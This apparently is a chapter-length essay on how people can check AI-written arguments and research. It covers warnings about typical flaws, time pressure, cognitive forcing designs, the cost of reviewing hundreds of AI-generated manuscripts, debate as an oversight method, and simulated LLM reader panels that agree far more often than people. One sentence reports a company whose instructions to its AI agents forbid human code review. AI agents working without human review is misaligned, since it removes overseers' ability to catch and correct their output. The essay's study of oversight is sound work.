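A warning about a typical flaw is more likely to help readers tell flawed arguments from sound ones, because it gives them something to check. A reader who knows that a system often generalises from a handful of cases can count the cases, and a sound argument should pass that check. Nahar and colleagues found that human readers were especially lenient towards hasty generalisations and false dilemmas, which present two options when there are more, so warnings might start with those. The language models were more lenient towards appeals to nature and tradition, so an AI reviewer might need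 different warnings.

Nahar and colleagues recommend contextual warnings and automatic detection of reasoning errors, but they tested neither. The introduction to fallacies they gave participants was itself a kind of specific warning, and those who saw no label did fairly well after reading it. Since every participant read it, there is no way to tell from the experiment how much it helped.

Readers may look for the flaw named in the warning and neglect others. Suppose that 40% of a system's flawed arguments have the named flaw, and that the warning reduces the share of these that our reader accepts from 45% to 22.5%. If nothing else changes, she now accepts 36% of all flawed arguments instead of 45%, and her d′ rises from about 1.2 to 1.4. But if she becomes less careful about other flaws and accepts 60% of the arguments that contain them, she again accepts 45% of all flawed arguments.

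A study that used only arguments with the flaw named in the warning would miss this loss and make the warning look like a success. A fair comparison of "written by AI", an error rate and a warning about a specific flaw would also need arguments with other flaws, and sound arguments that readers might wrongly think have the flaw they were warned about.

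## Does more time or enforced reflection help?

A reader who knows what kind of flaw to look for still needs time to find it. An organisation can remove her deadline. It can also hold back the AI's answer for, say, half a minute, require her to give her own answer before seeing the AI's, or make her write down her reasons.

Someone judging an AI's argument without a deadline can think for as long as she finds useful, whereas an enforced delay makes her wait even if she has nothing left to think about. If she answers before seeing the AI's argument, it may contradict her answer, and people are more critical of arguments that contradict them. Writing down her reasons makes her produce an argument of her own, and the argumentative theory predicts that she will mostly defend what she already thinks.

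### Hurrying people and slowing them down

Many experiments compare people who have to answer quickly with people who are told to think carefully. The careful group usually does better, but that could be because rushing hurts performance or because extra thought improves it. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020), in *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*, separated these two effects by adding a group that worked at its own pace. They gave 12 statistical problems with tempting wrong answers to 1,706 people recruited online in the United States. The table covers all but the 235 people who answered every problem twice.

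| Instruction | Typical time per problem | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Give the first answer that comes to mind | 25 seconds | 52.2% |
| Take as long as you want | 33 seconds | 58.9% |
| Reflect deeply before answering | 41 seconds | 61.6% |
| Take as long as you want, with a chance of a $0.50 bonus | 35 seconds | 60.6% |

Rushing clearly hurt performance, lowering it by 6.7 percentage points. The instruction to reflect raised it by 2.7 points, but that may be due to chance. The effect was statistically significant in only one of the main analyses (p = 0.049), and it shrank and was no longer significant once Lawson and colleagues controlled for participants' prior knowledge of statistics. The bonus had a similarly small and uncertain effect, and it costs more than telling people to reflect.

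Most of the gap between hurried and careful people therefore came from the hurry. The same caution applies to Shaw and Nave's experiment, which shows what people lose under a 30-second limit but doesn't show whether extra time would help.

People might improve if they slowed down much more than this group did. Lawson and colleagues doubt it, partly because large bonuses led the students in Nairobi to take much longer but seldom improved their performance. They also cite Payne and colleagues (2008), who found that people made worse decisions when they had to take longer than they naturally would. But the comparison group had no reason to rush. A reviewer with forty reports due by Friday is more like the hurried group, and she could gain a good deal from a later deadline.

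### First and second answers

Comparing groups doesn't show how any one person's answer changed on reflection, so researchers use the two-response method, in which a participant answers a problem quickly and then again after thinking. Some also set a short deadline for the quick answer and give people something to memorise, so that they have little chance to think.

The 235 people who answered twice in Lawson and colleagues' experiment got 50.7% right at first and 59.1% after reflection, which only brought them level with people who had answered once at their own pace. In a pilot with the bat-and-ball puzzle, 8 of 88 people were right at first and 28 were right after reflection. Of the 80 who had been wrong, between 20 and 28 corrected themselves, depending on how many people gave up a right answer, and at least 52 were still wrong.

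In *The Smart System 1*, Bago and De Neys (2019) used the method on the same puzzle and found that many of the people who were right in the end had already been right in their first, hurried answer. Reflection hadn't corrected these people's intuitions, but it may have let them check the answer. If expert reviewers work in a similar way, some of them sense on a first reading that an argument is wrong and need the extra time to find out why.

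Reflection did correct mistakes about the news. In *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) asked people to judge headlines quickly while holding something in memory, and then again without either constraint. After reflection, people believed false headlines less but true ones about as much as before, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. Reflection also didn't push them further towards headlines that suited their politics. People who judged each headline only once, without hurrying, also believed fewer false ones than the first group did in its rushed answers. This is more good evidence that haste harms judgment, but it doesn't show that extra time helps readers who are already unhurried.

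### Making people think before they follow an AI

Doctors and pilots use checklists and compulsory pauses to interrupt snap judgements. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

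Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they had to click a button to see the suggestion, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds for it to appear. The results below are for picking out the ingredient.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
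| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was right (arithmetic) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance by 16 points, and people corrected far more of the AI's mistakes. Yet their overall accuracy hardly changed. Buçinca and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for the questions the AI got right, but the other figures imply it fell by about five points. Some people must have been rejecting good suggestions or not looking at them.

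From these figures, d′ is about 0.2 for immediate suggestions and 0.5 for the forcing designs. So people seem to have become somewhat more discerning as well as stricter, though the difference in d′ is less than twice its rough standard error. On the questions the AI got wrong, they would still have done better without it.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show whether answering first works better than waiting. All three may have given people a moment to form their own view.

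Buçinca and colleagues also measured "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys hard thinking. They conclude that forcing helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than people who don't, but this depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy hard thinking went from 8% to 29% correct on the ingredient, and the others went from 9% to 26%, nearly the same gain. When the replacement had to be right too, the first group improved from 2% to 11%, while the second group's rise from 3% to 6% could be due to chance.

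Participants found the forcing designs more complicated. Those who enjoy hard thinking also liked them less, rating them 3.4 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for immediate suggestions. Across the experiment, people handled the AI's mistakes worst when they liked and trusted the system most. If an organisation lets its reviewers choose their own software, they may choose the version with which they catch the fewest errors.

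### Versions with language models

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, came closer to testing how people judge an argument. They gave 400 people two difficult logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and asked them to estimate the number of beans in each of two jars from photographs. Everyone answered unaided, saw advice from GPT-4o that might be right or wrong, and answered again. One group saw plain advice. The others saw advice with a warning to check it, with the model's less certain words highlighted, or with guidance that left them to work out the recommended answer themselves.

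These aids reduced overreliance, but they generally also made people follow good advice less often. With the implied answer, people were better at sticking to their own judgement when they should, but they took much more time. Only the plain warning improved people's choices about when to follow the advice, and only on the LSAT questions. In some cases, people gained more confidence after choosing wrongly between their own answer and the model's than after choosing correctly.

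Every group answered first, so Bo and colleagues can't say whether answering first helped. But their results do show that people still follow bad advice after committing to an answer. The study used only two logic questions, so the results may partly depend on which questions were chosen.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the field, lists cognitive forcing among the measures that help people rely on AI appropriately, while several other measures had no effect or did harm. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 people on judging the risk of violence in psychiatry. In it, three cognitive forcing measures failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among people who don't enjoy hard thinking.

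Slowing people down only when they are too trusting may help. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), forced pauses when users' trust was high reduced inappropriate reliance and made their final decisions more accurate. When trust was low, a message that the AI was thinking did not make people less likely to dismiss good advice. Pausing only when trust is high would also annoy reviewers less than pausing before every answer, but it requires measuring how much they trust the AI.

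### Questions about assumptions, and written reasons

A delay gives people more time but no guidance on how to use it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to direct readers' attention. In the study, 214 people reviewed five writing plans and drafts by GPT-4o, three of which contained planted errors. Before giving their verdict, some participants identified the assumptions behind each step of the plan, some considered what would happen if a key step were different, some did both, and the rest did neither.

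People who answered questions about assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and the researchers say these questions reduced overreliance most effectively. But this group differed significantly only from the group that considered a different step, which accepted the most flawed drafts, and not from people who answered no questions. In an analysis that allowed for differences between participants and tasks, the odds of a correct verdict were about half as high after questions about assumptions as after no questions. Until someone explains why the two analyses disagree, this experiment is poor evidence that such questions help.

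That is a little surprising, because looking for assumptions is much of what a good reviewer does. The design may be part of the reason, since GPT-4o wrote the assumptions and participants only had to tell them apart from a decoy. Picking out a stated assumption is much easier than noticing one nobody has mentioned, and it may not lead a reader to ask whether the assumption is true.

In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 21 participants make investment decisions with two assistants. One recommended funds, and the other commented on reasons the participant had already written. The second led to slightly better outcomes and helped people reflect on their own reasoning, but it took more effort and gave them fewer new ideas. Participants split evenly over which they preferred. The sample was tiny and no portfolio was objectively right, so the results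 justify only a larger test of the second assistant, using arguments whose flaws are known.

Reflection could also prepare people for a group discussion. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 1,173 Americans discussed public policies in groups of three. Beforehand, each spent seven minutes talking to a chatbot, writing answers to questions on their own, or watching an unrelated video. The chatbot and the written questions both had people consider what they thought, what they knew and what they were assuming, and how an opponent might reason.

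A language model then scored each discussion on qualities such as how well people justified their views and whether they respected counterarguments. Groups that had talked to the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video and 0.27 higher than those that had written alone. This implies that writing alone raised scores by only about 0.04 standard deviations compared with the video. The chatbot helped most in groups whose members disagreed.

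None of these scores measures whether anyone judged an argument correctly. Three people can justify their views politely and still accept a flawed argument, and the policies had no right answer to check their judgments against.

The kind of writing people do may matter more than whether they write at all. Li and colleagues cite Fernbach and others (2013), who found that people held less extreme views after explaining, step by step, how a policy would work, but not after listing reasons for their view. People discover gaps in their knowledge when they try to explain a mechanism, but they can usually find another reason for something they already believe. A reviewer could similarly reconstruct how an argument's premises lead to its conclusion before saying what she thinks of it. Less extreme views aren't necessarily more accurate, so this method too needs testing on sound and flawed arguments.

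### Does reflection correct errors or defend them?

The traditional view is that slow thinking corrects the mistakes of fast thinking, while the argumentative theory predicts that it mostly defends them. There is evidence for both. Reflection reduced belief in false headlines without changing belief in true ones. But in the second selective laziness experiment, people who wrote an argument for their quick answer abandoned valid and invalid answers about equally often.

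These results are easier to reconcile if reflection helps only when the reader already knows something that conflicts with her first answer. Lawson and colleagues included a problem about Linda, who is outspoken, studied philosophy and worries about social justice. Many people think she is more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A reader can correct herself if she knows the rule that two things together are never more probable than one of them alone. Without that rule, she can only compare Linda more carefully with her idea of a bank teller.

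At least a day before the main problems, Lawson and colleagues tested people's knowledge of the relevant rules with easier questions that had no tempting wrong answer. One was whether a car is more likely to have Bluetooth speakers, to be green, or both. Among people working at their own pace, those who missed both easy questions about a rule solved 26.5% of the harder problems that depended on it, compared with 68.5% for those who got both right. Part of this 42-point gap reflects general ability, because knowing an unrelated rule went with a gap of about 31 points. Knowing the specific rule still predicted success after the researchers allowed for that.

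The instruction to reflect did not help people who knew the rule any more than people who didn't, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. People who know a rule and can apply it may usually do so without being told to slow down. Suppose 40 out of 100 readers know enough to see a flaw, and 34 of them see it at their own pace. Unlimited reflection could then help at most six more readers see it, while a tight deadline could stop up to 34 from seeing it. Haste did seem to harm people who knew the rule more than people who didn't, which is consistent with this account, although the result was not quite significant.

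Knowledge isn't always enough, either. Some participants in the selective laziness experiments rejected their own invalid argument only when they thought it was a stranger's. They presumably knew enough to reject it the first time, but nothing had made them doubt it. Time alone doesn't create that doubt, but people might doubt an AI's answer if it differs from one they have already given. This is a reason to have people answer before they see the AI's answer rather than just making them wait, even though Buçinca and colleagues found no clear difference between the two.

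An unhurried reader could well find the flaw in the Aunt Dahlia argument on her own. More time is unlikely to help her if an AI-written report misuses a statistical test she has never studied, but a short conversation with a statistician might.

The effect of reflection is harder to predict for a reader who doubts that a perfect computer copy of someone's mind would be the same person. She may remember a counterexample to the premise, such as two copies running at once, and change her mind for a good reason. She may also spend the hour collecting reasons for her original view. An observer who saw only that she had become more confident couldn't tell which had happened.

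## What would careful human review of large volumes of AI research cost?

Reading one argument carefully takes one person little work. A second reader, a discussion or a debate multiplies that work, and AI systems can now write hundreds of arguments at once. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts on 372 problems, all written by an unreleased model. It withdrew three within a day because a sign error in one also invalidated two others that depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

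### Faster than anyone can read

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model attempted about 4,000 problems and that each result took three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) also quotes a mathematician who found it overwhelming just to read the abstracts, which fill about 40 pages.

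Mathematicians can write proofs in a programming language called Lean, which lets a computer check every step. About 42% of the main results came with a complete Lean proof. But four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) pointed out in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A computer can approve a flawless proof of slightly the wrong claim, so somebody still has to read the statement, though that is much quicker than reading the proof. A proof checker would help philosophers less, because it could at most confirm that an argument's conclusion follows from its premises, and people often dispute the premises.

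OpenAI's own checking did not keep up with the volume of results. When it released ten results in August, it formalised the proofs and took responsibility for their correctness, according to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the October manuscripts "raw research data" and warned that some results without a Lean proof might be wrong. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

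Better figures on what happens to reviewers over time come from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews, had grown 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold.

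| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Given these shares and the growth in volume, the number of pull requests that received a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and approved twice as many as before without commenting.

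Developers did not later have to undo a larger share of changes, and He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They warn that this measure misses slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. Reviewers of philosophy have no comparable measure.

Some developers want to drop human review altogether. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the software company StrongDM, whose instructions to its AI agents forbid human code review. The study itself warns that overloaded reviewers get tired and start to skim or skip reviews.

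The closest case to philosophy comes from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. Under a rule in *Attention Authors* (2025), its computer-science section accepts survey articles and position papers (which argue for a view and need not report any experiment) only after a journal or conference has reviewed and accepted them. 404 Media quotes arXiv's complaint that many submissions were "little more than annotated bibliographies", and The Decoder describes volunteer moderators struggling with the surge in submissions. The rule shifts the reading from these moderators to journal and conference reviewers, who are often volunteers too.

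### The price of reading 700 arguments

Suppose an organisation receives 700 AI-written arguments and has four people read each one for three hours. That takes

700 × 4 × 3 = 8,400 hours

or about 4.7 working years of 1,800 hours. At $100 an hour it would cost $840,000, or $1,200 per argument. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that the computing for each of OpenAI's results cost between $100 and $1,000, so careful reading could easily cost more than writing. An AI system that took three hours per argument and ran all year would keep about 19 reviewers busy full time at this rate.

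Three hours per reader may be too little for difficult work. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, said a colleague could not understand OpenAI's manuscript on one of his favourite problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promises better exposition and citations in future releases, which would save reviewers time. When readers can follow an argument, giving them more time is probably a poor use of money, since extra reflection did little for people already working at their own pace.

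A cheaper plan is to have one reader screen every argument for two hours and send the most doubtful 20% to the four-person panel. That takes

700 × 2 + 140 × 12 = 3,080 hours

or 1.7 working years. Each flawed argument now has two chances to slip through, though. If the first reader catches 60% of the flawed arguments and the panel catches 80% of those it sees, the organisation catches only 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of them, against 80% if the panel reads everything. These catch rates are assumptions, since no experiment described here measured them for AI-written research. The 48% also assumes that the panel does no better on flaws the first reader noticed than on the rest. If those flaws are the easy ones, the panel will catch more of them, but the total can never exceed the first reader's 60%.

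The table adds two more assumptions, that 100 of the 700 arguments are flawed and that the panel wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones it reads. Of the 140 arguments the first reader doubts, 60 are then flawed and 80 are sound.

| Procedure | Hours | Flawed arguments caught (of 100) | Sound arguments rejected (of 600) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel reads everything | 8,400 | 80 | 60 |
| One reader sends 20% to the panel | 3,080 | 48 | 8 |
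| One reader sends 40% to the panel | 4,760 | 66 | 20 |
| Two readers, and the panel reads only what they disagree about | 5,040 | 74 | 25 |
| Panel reads a random 20% | 1,680 | 16 | 12 |

(The third row assumes that the first reader is equally discerning but sets a lower threshold for doubt.)

Screening misses many more flaws than full review, but it also rejects far fewer sound arguments. On these assumptions, the two procedures distinguish flawed arguments from sound ones about equally well, with a d′ of about 2.1 for full review and 2.2 for the 20% screen. Screening is more lenient because an argument fails only if both the first reader and the panel reject it.

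Full review catches 32 more flawed arguments than the 20% screen but takes 5,320 more hours, which comes to about $16,600 for each extra flawed argument caught. That is cheap if the arguments are about whether a dangerous AI system is safe to release, but it would be hard to justify for 700 essays on personal identity that nobody plans to act on.

### Reading less without missing more

The table shows good results when the panel reads only the arguments on which two initial readers disagree. The two readers separately spend two hours on each argument, and their verdict stands if they agree. The panel would read about 187 arguments, and the whole process would catch 74 flawed arguments in 60% of the time that full review takes.

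The result depends on the two readers making their mistakes independently, which is doubtful when they read the same persuasive text. At worst, the second reader always agrees with the first, so the panel has nothing to read. The organisation has then paid for 2,800 hours of review that caught 60 flawed arguments and rejected 80 sound ones. Choosing readers with different training should help, as it does on a jury, because they are less likely to make the same mistakes.

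Random audits catch few flaws, but they can show how many the other procedures miss. Suppose the panel also reads a random 50 of the 560 arguments that the first reader approved, which takes 600 hours. With the numbers above, it should find about three flawed ones. If it finds ten, the first reader is missing far more than the organisation thought. The estimate is crude. If the panel finds three flawed arguments in 50, the share it would find flawed among all 560 could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. Like the spot checks that Gao and colleagues recommend, audits also give the first reader a reason to read properly.

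It also helps to check first the claims that others depend on. OpenAI's sign error invalidated three manuscripts, two of which relied on the third, so a reader who checked that one first could have saved others from reading the other two. OpenAI had sorted its 722 manuscripts into 372 families, each with a main result and sometimes consequences or alternative proofs. At 12 hours each, reading only the main results would take 4,464 hours, compared with 8,664 for all the manuscripts. Similarly, Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

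In mathematics, authors usually cite the results they use, so a reader can see which results an argument depends on. Philosophical arguments often rest on a premise that is unstated or looks harmless. A hurried reader listing the claims to check might well leave out premise 2 of the Aunt Dahlia argument. An AI system could draw up the list, but someone would still have to check it.

### How few judgements a debate needs

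Debate goes much further in checking only what matters, by following a single branch of an argument. In 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out how little of a debate the judge has to read. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (yes-or-no entries) in the transcript that a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict.

For a computation made up of s elementary steps, their upper limit is

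log₂ s + 3

For a computation of a million steps, that is about 23 entries, and doubling the length adds one more. In the cost model above, by contrast, twice as much text takes twice as many hours to review. If a person took ten minutes to judge each entry, all 23 would take just under four hours, about a third of the time the four-person panel spends on one argument.

This theorem applies to ideal debaters, and it counts entries without measuring how hard each one is to judge. A debate about a computation might end on whether two digits add up to a third, but a philosophical debate may end on a premise that a judge could think about for a year. The theorem also doesn't help with obfuscated arguments.

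The judge reads so few entries that even a few mistakes matter. Someone who judges each entry correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others, has only a 63% chance of getting all 23 right. An organisation could use some of the hours it saves to have several people judge each entry.

### Simulated readers

The cheapest panel is one in which a language model simulates every member. Panels of model judges did poorly in Carro and colleagues' experiments, but simulated readers could still help to sort arguments if they agreed and disagreed about as often as people do. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, tested whether they do, using Wason's four-card selection task.

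The human discussions came from DeliData, a public collection of 500 group chats about the task. Participants had each answered the task before the chat. For 100 of the groups, Shao created one AI agent per participant and told it to start from that participant's answer, because a model without an assigned starting answer solves the task far more often than people do. The agents then held their own discussion. All the agents ran on the same DeepSeek model, either in its ordinary chat mode or in a mode that reasons at length before answering.

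About a fifth of the people never posted, while the agents almost always spoke, so the fairest comparison covers the 45 human groups in which every person took part. All members ended up with the same answer in 51% of these human groups, compared with 85% of the simulated groups in chat mode and 96% of those in reasoning mode. Shao adopted this comparison only after seeing the results, but a second comparison, based on the answers people submitted in 98 groups, showed nearly identical gaps.

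The agents might simply have recognised a famous puzzle. To test this, Shao replaced the letters and numbers with the words maple, birch, lantern and candle but kept the logic the same. The table covers all 100 groups, and its last column is calculated from the other two.

| | Agreed on the right answer | Agreed on a wrong answer | Unanimous groups that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11% | 13% | 46% |
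| Chat mode | 54% | 32% | 63% |
| Reasoning mode | 84% | 12% | 88% |
| Chat mode, new words | 37% | 43% | 46% |
| Reasoning mode, new words | 25% | 74% | 25% |

(The figures for people count silent members by their last recorded selection, which makes agreement look rarer.)

In reasoning mode, the agents agreed almost every time, whether they were right or wrong. Agreement was a good sign that they had solved the familiar puzzle correctly, but when the rule was reworded, three-quarters of the unanimous groups were wrong. New research is more like the unfamiliar version, although the reworded rule was also less natural and no people tried it.

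Such a panel of simulated readers would be nearly useless for sorting arguments by disagreement, because only about 1% of the reasoning groups failed to agree on the reworded puzzle. At that rate, an organisation that sent human reviewers only the arguments the panel disagreed on would send nine out of 700.

Part of the agreement came from the discussion. On the original puzzle, 32% of chat-mode groups agreed on a wrong answer when the agents could read one another's messages, but only 5% did when Shao hid the messages. Collecting simulated verdicts separately might therefore be better. In reasoning mode, however, the agents in 91% of groups gave identical answers even without seeing one another's messages, so four simulated readers were not much more informative than one.

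An organisation can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from the simulated agreement. In a small extra study, Shao replayed a Japanese classroom discussion about the ethics of using AI in hiring, which has no right answer. The agents held to their opinions more than the students had, and agreed less. The study had only 20 students in five groups, so this reversal may not be reliable. The main results come from one puzzle and mostly one model, though a second model, Qwen3-14B, also agreed much more often than people did.

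Before relying on simulated readers, an organisation could test them on the 50 arguments from the random audit, to see whether they disagree with each other about the same arguments that divided the human panel. The panel will already have read these arguments, so the test would add almost nothing to the cost of human reading.
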